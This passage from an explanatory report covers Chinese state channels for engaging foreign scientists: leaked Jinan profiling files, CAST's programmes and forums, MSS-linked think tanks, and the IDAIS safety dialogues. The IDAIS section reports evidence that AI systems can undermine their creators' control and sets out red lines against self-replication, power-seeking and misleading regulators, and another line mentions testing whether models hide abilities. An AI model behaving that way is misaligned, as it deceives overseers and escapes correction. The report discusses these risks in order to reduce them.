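All the published accounts originate with NetAskari. The Russian technology site CNews, which covered the story on 12 November, relied on the American security site Dark Reading. Two days later the Epoch Times reported NetAskari's disclosure that the UFWD had used Jinan's system to study important people in Taiwan's chip industry and their connections. Newsweek did more, reading at least some of the documents and trying to reach the people concerned, but it worked from the same files. None of these accounts is an independent test of whether the files are authentic.

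NetAskari is the pseudonym of a cybersecurity researcher who has made similar finds before. *New Chinese surveillance leaves foreigners nowhere to hide* (Zheng, 2026) describes how the researcher found an unsecured Chinese web dashboard with a tab for looking up journalists' files. The researcher expected automatically generated mock data, but the German broadcaster DW presented the dashboard as part of a working police system. In *China's massive data leak of military secrets*, about an earlier leak of what appeared to be military data, NetAskari wrote that the material seemed real judging by the samples, but acknowledged being unable to speak for the full set and welcomed help from aeronautical engineers. This is a decent record for an anonymous source, though readers still cannot tell who NetAskari is or exactly how the Jinan files left the university.

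Better-known parties brought two other leaks of this kind to light. Ohlberg's *Outsourcing Influence* (2026) discusses internal documents from GoLaxy, a Beijing company that is affiliated with the Chinese Academy of Sciences and used AI for influence campaigns on Western social media. A research institute at Vanderbilt University found and archived the documents before The New York Times reported on them, so an institution with a reputation to lose vouches for the copy. CSET's *Data leak shows Chinese firm compiled data social media posts of millions* reports that an Australian company obtained the database of Shenzhen Zhenhua Data Technology, which had compiled data on millions of people, and that two named researchers wrote a paper about it.

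The Jinan files are better evidence of purpose than the Zhenhua data, because the Jinan centre wrote down what its profiles were for. The researchers who studied the Zhenhua data argued that it was a tool for Chinese intelligence, military and security agencies, but they inferred this largely from what the database contained and how it was built.

Neither the university nor the Taiwanese company has confirmed or denied Newsweek's report. When Tatlow rang a number on the university's website, a recording said that "the subscriber" was not reachable. Someone at the company said it would answer an email if it had anything to say. Tatlow also tried and failed to speak to the two employees. Newsweek withheld their names and stressed that being a target is no sign of wrongdoing.

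The files are probably genuine. They fit what the university openly says about its place under the UFWD, and local united front offices are known to buy databases to keep track of people. But a well-informed forger could have known both things. NetAskari could allow a better test by giving a full copy to a university or forensic laboratory, which could examine the dates in the files and compare the profiles with old versions of their LinkedIn pages. Those details would be tedious to fake for hundreds of people.

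Even if the files are authentic, the centre may have exaggerated some of what it wrote about itself. Many of the documents include a claim that senior officials have read them. The frequent readers listed include the state security authority in Guangdong province and Pan Yue, a deputy head of the UFWD who was in charge of the Overseas Chinese Affairs Office in early 2021, shortly before the centre opened. Feng and Tatlow could not confirm these claims but find them plausible, and they point out that having a report read by superiors is a badge of honour. That prestige also gives the centre a reason to exaggerate its readership.

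If state security officers did receive the reports, the line between united front work and intelligence would be as blurred in practice as Joske describes. One official could use a profile to write a conference invitation, while another used it to plan a covert approach. But the claim about who read the documents covers many files in the trove, and Feng and Tatlow do not link either reader to the semiconductor files.

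There is no public evidence that anyone approached any of the 11 people. The centre recommended a course of action, which other bodies with money and contacts abroad would have had to carry out. They may have done so quietly, or they may not have acted at all. A good list of names would not by itself make such an effort succeed. The Wilson Center's *The Diaspora and China’s Foreign Influence Activities* finds that Beijing has had only limited success in mobilising people of Chinese descent, and that active attempts tend to irritate their host countries.

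### Who was tasked

The centre's account of its own mandate is direct written evidence of tasking. So is the Silicon Valley association's agreement with Sichuan, but that agreement covered overseas talent in general. The Jinan centre, which works for the UFWD, studied one strategic industry and produced a short list of individuals.

The centre exists to complete the UFWD's tasks, but Feng and Tatlow do not quote a specific instruction to study chip engineers. The department may have commissioned the work, or the centre's staff may have chosen a fashionable subject to attract the attention of someone important. A dated request from Beijing, or a payment for this study, would show that the department commissioned it.

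The tasking also extends only to the centre, not to the engineers it profiled. The 11 people did not apply to be on the list and may not know that it exists. Unlike members of the Western Returned Scholars Association, who chose to join an organisation, they need not have any tie to the united front. It would be wrong for an employer or a security service to hold a place on this list against someone. It would be worse to extend the suspicion to other ethnic Chinese engineers, since the centre selected only 11 of the 440 it had identified. The Wilson Center warns that policies against Beijing's targeting of the diaspora can sow ethnic division, which then reinforces the Party's own message.

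### Whether the centre studied AI researchers

No known file in the trove profiles AI researchers. The closest thing is a remark in CNews, citing Dark Reading, that the system sometimes helps the Chinese government plan influence operations against senior figures in the AI industry. The claim is second-hand and isn't tied to a particular document. It may refer to the semiconductor files, because journalists often treat chip companies as part of the AI industry.

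Chips are nonetheless closely tied to AI, because developers need large numbers of advanced processors to train and run their models. The centre's plan to end China's reliance on foreign chips explicitly includes Nvidia's, which much of the AI industry uses. An official who wants Chinese chip companies to catch up probably wants Chinese AI developers to catch up too.

The method would also be easy to reuse on AI researchers, who publish under their own names, usually list their employers, and can be linked to professional contacts through their co-authors. A centre that could sort 12,000 chip professionals could probably sort as many AI researchers more easily. If it used the same filter, it would drop most foreign researchers early and keep those it took to be ethnic Chinese, including people whose families left China generations ago.

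## The China Association for Science and Technology and its international forums

The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST) works openly, unlike the Jinan centre, which compiled its list without telling the people on it. CAST invites foreign scientists to conferences, publishes the terms of its programme for overseas talent and represents Chinese science in international bodies. Many foreign researchers will deal with CAST or one of its member societies without coming across a recruitment station.

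### A Party-led body outside the UFWD

According to its 2022 budget, which CSET has translated, CAST dates from September 1958, when the Party's Central Committee approved the merger of a federation of scientific societies with an association for popular science. On its English-language page *About Us*, CAST calls itself China's largest "non-governmental" organisation of scientists and engineers, with 210 national member societies, and discloses in the same sentence its role as a bridge to the Party. "Non-governmental" does not mean independent here, since the charter that CAST's congress passed in May 2021 defines it as a people's organisation led by the Communist Party.

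Article 4 of the charter gives the leading role to CAST's Party group, a committee of senior Party members who set the association's direction and ensure it carries out Party policy. Article 5 commits CAST to independent and democratic management and to open academic debate. These commitments are hard to reconcile with Article 4 except on matters where the Party has no firm view.

On 11 July 2026 CAST's national committee elected Wang Guangqian, a hydraulics scientist, as chairman. Caixin's *Hydraulics Scientist Tapped to Lead China's Top Science Association* (2026) reports that his predecessor, Wan Gang, had held the post for a decade. According to the CPPCC's *Wang Guangqian elected chairman of CAST National Committee* (2026), Wang told the committee to uphold the Party's overall leadership. The Secretariat handles daily business, and its first secretary, He Junke, also heads the Party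 group, so he is responsible for both the association's daily operations and its politics.

CAST's charter lists state appropriations first among its sources of money, ahead of grants, donations, membership fees and business income. Much of CAST's work does not involve foreigners. Its 2022 budget covers 16 affiliated units, including a science museum, a publishing house and a service centre for rural technology.

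CAST's charter does not mention the UFWD. In 2016 the Party's Central Secretariat approved the plan to hold CAST's next congress (科技日报, 2016). The Secretariat also leads the Western Returned Scholars Association, but the UFWD manages that association on its behalf. Nothing suggests a similar arrangement at CAST, so by the test of subordination it answers to the Party leadership rather than to a united front organ.

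CAST has ties to the united front. Its chairman is a vice-chairman of the CPPCC, and the rules of its Shanghai branch describe the branch as a participating body of the city's CPPCC. The charter's aim of uniting scientists around the Party as widely as possible also resembles united front language. Whether CAST is part of the united front system depends on how broadly one defines the system. Mattis, who includes the Chinese Academy of Sciences among bodies that do united front work, would probably include CAST too.

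CAST also has authority over its member societies, which foreign scientists know better than CAST itself. A national society that wants to join needs at least 1,000 individual members and a working Party organisation. It must then accept CAST's leadership and carry out the tasks CAST gives it. A chemical society still works mostly on chemistry, but CAST has the formal power to give it other tasks.

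### Speaking for Chinese science

CAST's first foreign role is to represent Chinese scientists. In a 2016 interview, Zhang Jiansheng, then head of its international department, said the department coordinated the membership of CAST and its societies in more than 300 international scientific organisations. It helped Chinese scientists win posts in them, worked on international recognition of engineering degrees and arranged strategic dialogues with scientists from other countries. It also kept in touch with overseas Chinese scientific groups.

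Much of this is routine committee work. In May 2026 more than 70 people attended a meeting of China's committee for the International Science Council, the umbrella body for national academies and scientific unions. CAST's *2026 Plenary Meeting of the China National Committee* (2026) records that a member of CAST's Party group addressed them. A Party official's presence there is normal in China, and a foreign partner can infer very little from it. An international union that refused to deal with CAST or its societies would probably lose its Chinese members, and with them a large share of the field.

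### The HOME programme

CAST's second foreign role is to bring overseas expertise to China. It does this mainly through the HOME programme (Help Our Motherland through Elite Intellectual Resources from Overseas). CAST launched the programme in February 2004 with 35 overseas science and technology groups, according to China Daily (2019). Fedasiuk and Weinstein drew part of their sample of associations from the programme's overseas contacts.

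The programme appoints "special experts" for three years at a time. A CAST notice of August 2022 requires Chinese citizens to support the Party's line, and foreign citizens to have a long record of friendliness towards China and be willing to contribute to its scientific progress and prosperity. Both need at least two years of study or work abroad and an existing partner in China. The application form asks whether candidates are of Chinese descent, though the notice doesn't require them to be. The model entry describes a foreign national who spent 16 years on public health in China, mainly tuberculosis control.

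The experts' duties are more specific than those of ordinary members of the returned scholars' association. They are to publicise the programme, recommend overseas talent, research results and projects, and suggest further experts, and they may take on other tasks by agreement. In return, CAST invites them to meetings, passes on their suggestions and gives them priority when it nominates people for awards, research projects and editorial boards. The notice does not mention pay. Its 93 priority specialities include AI, high-performance computing and advanced semiconductor materials, but not AI safety.

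CAST appointed 619 experts for the period from January 2023 to December 2025, according to China Daily's *BSC members employed as 2022 HOME Program distinguished experts* (2023). Some already had careers in China. For example, the Nantong government's *Rugao talent selected as special expert for CAST program* (2023) reports the selection of a local semiconductor company's founder. An expert who accepts these duties has taken on a job for a Party-led body, which is far more informative than membership alone. But CAST assigns the job, which is to find people and projects, so accepting it isn't evidence that a united front organ has tasked the expert.

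The programme reaches local companies and laboratories through workstations and larger "work bases". Under Hubei province's trial rules, a workstation collects local companies' needs for technology and staff, then advertises them overseas. This resembles the work of a recruitment station, except that it starts in China. Other workstations look more like ordinary research partnerships, such as one at an agricultural academy in Hainan that was set up to study tropical seaweed with South-East Asian countries.

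The programme may also be less impressive in practice than it sounds. An application form from Dazhou, a city in Sichuan, describes a base that opened in March 2023 with five staff and 300,000 renminbi a year for its activities. The base, in a technology zone with 2,802 companies, listed 22 overseas scientists and had no partner organisations abroad.

CAST's two foreign roles overlap because the same learned societies take part in both. A 2020 application form for HOME funding lists the Chinese society for mechanics as the applicant. The society could use its normal international contacts to run a HOME project, and a visiting engineer might never learn which budget paid for the seminar.

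### The science ministry's diplomats

The Ministry of Science and Technology also matches Chinese needs with foreign expertise, but it works through embassies. According to a CSET summary, the ministry's science and technology diplomats serve in 52 countries. They follow breakthroughs in their host countries and look for investments that might suit Chinese companies. In China, ministry staff ask companies which technical problems are holding them back, so the diplomats know what to look for.

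Fedasiuk, Weinstein and Puglisi (2021) studied 642 reports that these diplomats filed between 2015 and 2020, and counted which technologies the government most wanted and where it hoped to get them. CSET (2023) called the ministry's demands an extensive "wishlist". In both the wishlist and the Hubei workstations, a company's problem leads to a search abroad. The diplomats also deal with overseas professional associations, so the embassy and CAST could both approach one association about the same technology.

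A foreign scientist can easily see that a diplomat represents a government, but an invitation from a learned society's youth committee looks like one from colleagues, which it usually is.

### The Wenzhou summit

CAST, the Zhejiang provincial government and the World Association of Young Scientists held the World Young Scientist Summit in Wenzhou, Zhejiang, from 23 to 25 October 2026. *Young scientists seek cross-border ties as AI reshapes research* (Mi Xingang, 2026) reported nearly 800 participants, 88 per cent of them under 45. They came from 62 countries and regions, up from 47 the year before, according to the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily.

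郑 (2026) reports in *2026世界青年科学家峰会在浙江温州开幕* that the speakers included the Fields medallist Efim Zelmanov and the president of the international chemistry union, who spoke about women in science. CAST signed an agreement with the World Academy of Sciences, which supports research in developing countries, to fund 100 research visits to China a year. Such a visit could be a real opportunity for a young scientist in Africa or South Asia, whatever CAST hopes to gain from it.

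The annual theme was youth action in the AI era. He Junke gave a speech calling for open-source platforms, shared data, research ethics and a full role for young scientists in the global governance of technology (周 and 万, 2026, *2026世界青年科学家峰会在温州举行*). The session on AI was mostly about business. A local news report describes talks on medical uses, advice on founding a company and contract signings, then lists the host district's industrial strengths. The report's closest reference to safety is the word "trusted" in the name of a new platform for connecting AI agents.

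The organisers also published information about young scientists. One report covered embodied AI, meaning robots and other machines that act in the physical world. It traced where researchers in the field work and how they move between places. More than half were in China or the United States. A separate list named 20 promising people in quantum technology. State television, quoted in 第一财经's *2026世界青年科学家峰会召开 多项成果对外发布* (2026), called the list an "observation window" on young talent worldwide. The report and the list could both help a science-policy office or a recruiter. Unlike the Jinan files, they are public, and being on the list is presumably good for a career.

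Wenzhou's leaders judge the summit partly by what it brings the city. They credit it with 1,244 projects and 652 "high-level" foreign recruits over its history, but do not say how many would have come anyway. Science and Technology Daily counted 7,400 visits by experts, while Zhejiang Daily reported the figure as 7,400 young scientists, although some people must have come more than once.

### The Chongqing forum and AI safety

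CAST and the Chongqing city government organised the World Science and Technology Development Forum, which ran from 21 to 23 October. Mi Xingang's *WSTDF* (2026) puts attendance at about 800, including scientists, company executives and representatives of international scientific bodies. Before the forum, a Chongqing newspaper said guests would come from nearly 40 countries and regions. Speakers at the opening included the city's Party secretary, CAST's chairman, the president of the World Federation of Engineering Organizations and, by video, a United Nations under-secretary-general, according to 凤凰网's *2026年世界科技与发展论坛在渝开幕 袁家军出席并致辞 王光谦致辞并宣布开幕* (2026).

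Xinhua reported two weeks later that the forum had "highlighted AI safety". The article, *As AI moves deeper into scientific research, experts weigh its promise, limits* (2026), names no session or speaker on the subject. It seems to use "safety" to mean keeping AI reliable and controllable when it helps with research. None of the 12 parallel sessions listed in 华龙网's *2026年世界科技与发展论坛在渝开幕 一批成果集中发布* (2026) was about AI safety. They covered subjects such as hydrogen, electric vehicles, robots, biosecurity and deep-space exploration. The forum's list of ten technologies to watch included autonomous research agents, which raise safety questions, and AI safety may have come up in the session on robots or in a speech, but it was a minor subject.

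State media mostly quoted foreign guests on their own fields and included some mild disagreement. A hydrogen researcher from Quebec warned that exporting hydrogen does not suit every region. Kenneth Grattan, a British engineer, recommended fibre-optic sensors for Chongqing's bridges and roads and praised collaboration across disciplines. A later Xinhua article about AI in Chinese laboratories included Grattan's support for collaboration and a warning from Nils Stenseth, a Norwegian professor, against leaving the choice of disease models entirely to AI. The articles did not quote either man praising the Party or its policies, but they used the men's remarks as evidence that respected foreigners want to work with China.

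The organisers counted this publicity as a result in itself. 凤凰网's *2026年世界科技与发展论坛在渝闭幕* (2026) gives a closing tally of more than 100 media outlets, 13,000 articles and posts, and 210 million "exposures". It also lists eight signed projects and seven policy reports with 56 suggestions for Chongqing's development. The foreign guests probably contributed little to those reports, because teams of experts had spent four months on them and discussed them with city leaders on the first afternoon.

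### What an invited researcher would be joining

A foreign AI safety researcher at either forum would be attending a scientific meeting that the host city also uses to attract investment projects and recruits, and that CAST uses to present China as open to the world. The science can still be good. None of the reports on either forum mentions a united front department. The head of Zhejiang's provincial CPPCC spoke at the Wenzhou opening, but provincial leaders routinely open large conferences, so this is only a weak affiliation.

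The more likely risks are fairly ordinary. A cautious remark about AI regulation could appear in an article on the benefits of cooperation. A friendly dinner could lead to the offer of an advisory title whose duties include recommending colleagues. Some guests would welcome the title, and it may be harmless, but they should tell their employer before they accept.

Guests can easily find out much of this in advance. The invitation should name the body that planned the session, which is often more informative than the forum's name. In Wenzhou, the youth committees of national societies planned all 12 parallel sessions, so a guest could have looked up the members of the relevant committee and asked them who else was coming. Guests may also want to ask who pays for travel and whether the programme includes press interviews, a signing ceremony or factory visits. If the organisers offer a post,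 CSET's tracker of Chinese talent programmes may show which body oversees it.

The previous year's closing report is the best guide to what the organisers want, because it lists the results they were proud of. The Chongqing forum moves to Shaanxi province in 2027, and anyone invited there can read this year's closing report first. If AI safety again has no session of its own, a researcher who mainly wants to discuss it would probably do better at the World AI Conference in Shanghai.

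## Policy dialogues run by bodies tied to Chinese intelligence

In *Spies and Lies* (2022), Alex Joske argues that officers of the Ministry of State Security ran the China Reform Forum, a Beijing think tank, under cover and used it to persuade influential foreigners that China would rise peacefully and gradually liberalise. If he is right, many of the foreigners who visited it in the early 2000s did not know who had invited them, unlike guests at CAST's forums, which carry CAST's own name. The China Reform Forum is the closest precedent for an unofficial policy dialogue that secretly served the Chinese state. There is good evidence that the hosts were intelligence officers, but much less that they changed any government's policy.

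### How the operation worked, by Joske's account

The officers used policy and cultural organizations as cover. Joske said in an interview with Kuo (2023) that the ministry's Social Investigation Bureau had run the China Reform Forum since its founding. Officers appeared as its leaders and scholars, and the forum passed for a reform-minded institution close to China's leadership. That closeness was partly real, because its figurehead, Zheng Bijian, was a senior propaganda official. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, citing Joske's book *Spies and Lies* among other sources, names the China International Cultural Exchange Center as a front that the ministry maintains to meet foreign China scholars and think-tank experts.

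The hosts chose guests who had influence or might soon have it. *On the Sophisticated Intelligence Apparatus That Fooled the World*, an extract from Joske's book, describes a talk in Washington in April 2001 by Lin Di, the secretary-general of a Chinese cultural exchange organisation. Lin had welcomed dozens of American officials, China scholars, congressional staff and retired diplomats to Beijing. Joske identifies him as the head of the Social Investigation Bureau, then the ministry's main unit for operations in the United States. *Spies and Lies*, Jensen's review of the book, explains that future leaders are easy to meet in the American system. Scholars of China also need access to the country, and the authorities can withdraw it if they dislike what the scholars write.

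In return, the hosts offered inside knowledge and meetings with Party leaders. Some guests could also make money. In *How China's state security controls its narrative in the West*, Joske told Lee that Bob Hawke, the former Australian prime minister, visited China in 1993 at the invitation of a think tank that worked with the ministry. The think tank's secretary-general then set up a company with Hawke to sell foreign businesses access to Chinese officials. Joske thinks Hawke did not realise that his partners were undercover officers and their associates.

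Zheng gave a widely circulated speech in November 2003 about China's "peaceful rise". In private, a vice-president of the forum, whom Joske identifies as a career ministry officer, told American diplomats that China would inevitably become more democratic and would have to reckon with the Tiananmen massacre. Guests took this message home without the ministry needing to recruit them. A professor who wrote that Chinese insiders expected reform would be honestly reporting what they had told him, and his readers would probably trust him more than a Chinese newspaper.

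### Who the hosts were

Joske worked outwards from the ministry, much as he had in his study of the united front system. He used memoirs, old court cases and interviews with retired intelligence officers to identify a few people who had worked under cover, then followed them from one organisation to the next. He estimated that only one clue in a hundred led to a meaningful discovery.

The National Interest's *How Spies Spread the Myth of China’s Peaceful Rise*, a favourable review, notes that two magazines and two front groups of the Social Investigation Bureau had once used the forum's registered address. Unrelated bodies can share a building, so the address alone would be weak evidence, but it is much more convincing given that officers held posts in several of the organisations.

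The law professor Julian Ku reviews Joske's book sceptically in *How China's Spies Fooled an America That Wanted to be Fooled* (Ku, 2023), but he thinks Joske is on solid ground in showing that the ministry penetrated almost every kind of high-level exchange between the two countries from the 1990s to the 2010s. The financier George Soros has himself described how the ministry took over his foundation's effort to support Chinese civil society in the 1980s.

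It is harder to know who decided what the officers said. The embassy cables WikiLeaks published record the vice-president's remarks about democracy, but not any instructions he was given. Joske points out that the vice-president kept his posts after the cables came out, which would be surprising if he had been speaking only for himself. His superiors probably approved of the message, or at least saw a use for it.

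Jensen writes that American intelligence knew about the ministry's role in promoting the "peaceful rise", and suggests that American diplomats may have used the meetings to collect intelligence themselves. The embassy quoted the forum's undercover officers in dozens of cables, but diplomats often report remarks they do not believe.

### Whether the message changed policy

Joske calls the operation "stunningly successful". The message reached influential people, including Henry Kissinger, who described Zheng's account as a "quasi-official policy statement". Joske also told Kuo that Washington's policy of encouraging China to become a "responsible stakeholder" in the international order was partly a response to contacts with the forum.

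However, officials can respond to a message without believing it. Brown (2022), a scholar who has worked on China for 25 years, recalls in the critical review *China's greatest enemy* that "peaceful rise" met so much resistance from American and other diplomats that Beijing had to change it to "peaceful development". Brown adds that American officials such as Robert Zoellick were asking China to say more about its intentions, which suggests uncertainty about China more than trust in it.

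Ku finds other reasons why American officials believed the message. In the early 2000s China was not actively pressing its claims in the South China Sea, and the United States was busy with terrorism and two wars. Policymakers wanted a quiet relationship with China and had some evidence that one was possible. Brown similarly argues that there was significant interest in political reform inside the Chinese government in the 1980s, so foreigners who hoped for reform were not simply dupes. Brown also says it would have been fair for Joske to put his claims to the people he criticises, and presumes he did.

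The most plausible effect is modest. Ku agrees with Joske that the United States kept to its policy of engagement for too long, and steady reassurance from insiders may have helped delay the change. It is impossible to say by how much, because anyone who already wanted to believe the insiders would have needed little persuading.

### A think tank that admits its tie

The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a large foreign-policy think tank in Beijing, belongs to the same ministry but does much less to hide it. *Profile of MSS-Affiliated PRC Foreign Policy Think Tank CICIR* (2011), by the Open Source Center, an American government office that monitors foreign media, put CICIR's staff at 380. Between June 2009 and December 2010, 53 per cent of the articles on foreign topics in CICIR's main Chinese journal were about the United States.

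In 2009 a magazine published by the state news agency Xinhua described CICIR as "subordinate" to the Ministry of State Security. Chinese media rarely acknowledge this, and CICIR said on its website only that it submitted its research to "relevant government departments". The American political scientist David Shambaugh, quoted in the Open Source Center's profile of CICIR, says the ministry pays most of the institute's bills. A former president of CICIR became minister of state security in 2007, but the Open Source Center found no other senior ministry official who had worked there. Many of its staff may therefore be career analysts who mostly read and write.

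Experts disagree about whether to call CICIR a front. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission does, and lists it beside the China International Cultural Exchange Center. But Mattis (2012), in a review of the reference book *Historical Dictionary of Chinese Intelligence*, objects to calling CICIR a cover organisation. He says its analysts will admit their affiliation and that the institute "is as it presents itself". He adds that a scholarly journal had covered the Chinese intelligence services' think tanks by 2002. Because a foreign guest can learn about the institute's ties by asking, "front" seems the wrong word.

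Some foreign guests have not asked about CICIR's ties to the ministry, or have not reported them. The Washington Times (2011) reported that more than 100 leaked American embassy cables mentioned CICIR, some without identifying those ties. When Joe Biden, then vice-president, met CICIR's head and four other think-tank experts in August 2011, the official schedule described the meeting as a discussion with academics.

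CICIR also writes about AI. On 13 May 2026, as Donald Trump's visit to China began, it published an essay on how the two countries could coexist. According to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026), a newsletter article, the essay cites the International AI Safety Report and warns that loss of control over AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial problems, among others. The essay argues that only China and the United States have the capacity to lead an effective international response. The head of CICIR's institute for technology and cyber security also wrote about AI for China-US Focus in December 2025.

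These publications show that CICIR has people who could take part in an AI dialogue, but they don't show whether any have done so, with whom or on what terms. The institute holds closed-door meetings with foreign guests, and any discussion of AI at them might leave no public record. If a CICIR researcher is on a delegation list, a foreign organiser can at least expect that person to have read the same safety reports as the other guests.

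### Why an organiser should not treat this as united front work

Joske studied the UFWD before writing about spies, and came to doubt that it could be behind the most ambitious operations because it had too little expertise in foreign politics and some important agents of influence had no significant links to it. He now thinks intelligence officers orchestrate most of the Party's high-level influence operations. In his view, an officer who works through a united front group is doing "professional intelligence work masquerading as something else".

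The two kinds of work still overlap. Joske told Kuo that the UFWD and other organs build networks of friendly people, and that the Social Investigation Bureau often recruits from those networks. He has also testified that the UFWD itself contributes significantly to covert operations abroad, so the two are less distinct than his book suggests.

An organiser needs to know the difference because the usual checks look for united front titles, which an undercover officer may not have. The Western Returned Scholars Association publishes its tie to the UFWD, and CPPCC seats are public, but checking for such links could miss the person who most needed attention. It might instead flag a chemist who doesn't know that the ministry has considered recruiting them.

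Repeating the official line is also weak evidence of ties to intelligence. MERICS's *Whispering advice roaring praises* (2024) counts more than 1,900 active think tanks in China and finds that they help both make and promote policy. A guest who defends Beijing's position may simply be doing a think-tank scholar's normal job.

The risks to participants differ too. A united front official is usually content with a good relationship and a favourable report of the event, but Joske says the officers behind the China Reform Forum also ran secret agents in the United States and tried to blackmail or corrupt some of the scholars they met. For an AI dialogue, the greater risk may come after the conference, when a friendly contact offers a younger researcher a fee for a short paper on the laboratory's unpublished work. The organiser should tell participants beforehand whom to call if that happens,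 probably their employer's security staff or the national security service.

### The case for meeting them anyway

The best reason to talk to a body like CICIR is that decision-makers read what it writes. CSIS's *China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR)*, a short profile by an American think tank, credits it with significant influence on how Chinese leaders think about foreign policy. Shambaugh called the Party's top foreign-policy group CICIR's "principal customer". A columnist in The Korea Times (2020) writes that CICIR is known to have its own channel to the top leadership, while other scholars compete fiercely to get their notes read. According to *China’s Foreign Policy Research Institutes*, a professor's report may get no further than a leader's secretary, who decides which submissions to pass on.

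In DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024), an American participant in a dialogue on military AI, a former senior official, says that every meeting probably includes someone whose job is to collect information on the Americans. The official welcomes this, saying "We actually want to impart information" and that a report sent through Chinese intelligence delivers it faster. The Americans also report to their own government. They met Pentagon officials before the Thailand meeting and planned to meet them again afterwards.

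In one of that group's exercises, participants imagined that an error in a weapon's algorithm had killed another country's pilot, and found that neither side would believe it was an accident. The group then worked on standards for testing military AI and investigating accidents. If a Chinese intelligence officer had reported all this accurately to China's leaders, the Americans would have achieved part of their aim.

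However, the officer might not report it accurately. Intelligence services look for threats and weaknesses, so an American's frank account of how a system failed could reach Beijing as information about American capabilities, without the safety lesson.

Foreign guests can also misread what they hear. John Tkacik, a former State Department intelligence official, told The Washington Times that American universities and think tanks take CICIR's researchers at face value, although the institute offers off-the-record insights to shape foreign opinion. In 2009, for example, one of its vice-presidents told the American embassy that significant American nuclear cuts would pressure China to be more open about its own build-up. He may have believed this, but the argument also served China's interests. Larry Wortzel, a former military intelligence officer, was less worried, and found CICIR's people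 professional and good at explaining the politics behind Party decisions.

Ku also favours continued meetings, as long as Americans apply an "MSS discount" to what most Chinese participants tell them. The discount should be large for statements about China's intentions, which a visitor has no way to check. It can be much smaller for technical claims, such as that a certain method can test whether a model hides its abilities, because the visitor can try the method at home.

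Organisers can manage much of the remaining risk through the agenda. Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, think US–China dialogues could help reduce the dangers of advanced AI, but warn that participants might spread knowledge of how to build more dangerous systems or accidentally disclose what existing ones can do. A simple precaution is to assume that the ministry will receive full notes and choose topics where that would do no harm. Procedures for investigating an accident would probably be safe to discuss, but unpublished details of how a laboratory trains its models would not.

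## The International Dialogues on AI Safety and Concordia AI

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are unofficial meetings, run by an American non-profit, where Chinese and Western scientists discuss extreme risks from AI. Unlike the private conversations at the China Reform Forum, each meeting ends with a public statement of what the participants asked for. Concordia AI is a separate social enterprise in Beijing that hosts its own forums in China and sent a delegation to the United States in autumn 2026.

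### Five meetings since 2023

Four computer scientists convened the first dialogue in October 2023: Yoshua Bengio from Montreal, Stuart Russell from Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin from Tsinghua University in Beijing. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and Zhang is a former president of the Chinese search company Baidu. They met at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), an announcement from Russell's research centre, includes the meeting's statement in English and Chinese.

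Its 19 signatories warned that AI may threaten humanity's existence in the coming decades. They wanted governments to register every model above a certain capability level, including open-source copies, and to monitor large data centres. Operators would have to immediately shut down any system that crossed a "red line", along with all its copies. The signatories also asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

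The second dialogue, in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, produced IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which sets out five red lines. Under the statement, no AI system should be able to replicate or upgrade itself without explicit human approval. No system should unduly increase its own power, substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks by itself. The fifth line rules out systems that can consistently mislead their designers or regulators about the other four. To enforce the red lines, the participants suggested that a country's access to global markets should depend on an international audit of whether its AI rules meet a common standard.

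In Venice that September, the group asked states to cooperate on safety even while they compete over AI capabilities. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposes requiring developers to submit a "safety case" before releasing a sufficiently capable model. This is a quantitative argument that the system is safe, like those engineers submit in other dangerous industries. The signatories also wanted research into verification, so that one state could eventually check another's declarations about its large training runs. Possible methods included outside audits and mechanisms built into AI chips.

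The fourth dialogue, held in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025, was about deception by AI systems. According to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, the series' own record of its meetings, the participants cited growing evidence that some systems can already undermine their creators' attempts to control them, and sometimes do. They asked for compulsory safety evaluations, monitoring before and after release, and an international body to help verify that nobody crosses the red lines.

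The most recent meeting, at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, dealt with cyberattacks and biological weapons. Tsinghua AIR, the institute that Zhang founded, published the full statement in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The participants expected people with very few resources to gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year. They wanted governments and developers to agree on levels of hacking ability that would trigger testing before release and, where necessary, a delay, with a "legal compact" to make this binding. A delay matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because a developer can't recall one after publishing it. To reduce biological risks, the participants recommended filtering dangerous material out of open-weight models' training data and making it compulsory to screen orders for synthetic DNA.

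Many Chinese professional associations leave things out when they translate their web pages, which is a reason to compare the English and Chinese versions of the London statement. The Chinese version keeps the demands that a Chinese official would be most likely to find awkward, including the legal compact and the delays for open-weight models. In the English version, the stakes are trillions of dollars and millions of lives, while in the Chinese they are hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. The definitions of "non-state actors" also differ slightly. These differences look more like hurried translation than an attempt to tell two audiences different things.

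### Who runs the dialogues and pays for them

The Safe AI Forum organises the series. The Forum began in 2023 as a project of FAR.AI, an AI safety non-profit, and *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025) announced its independence. FAR.AI's chief executive sits on the Forum's board in a personal capacity. The Forum's own page, *Our mission*, gives its status as 501(c)(3), the standard American tax status for charities.

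The known grants also come from American funders. Good Ventures, a foundation, records two grants totalling $1,167,513 that Open Philanthropy recommended for the forum's policy work. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists $300,000 for the dialogues in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026. Together the grants total about $1.6 million, but the forum may have other income.

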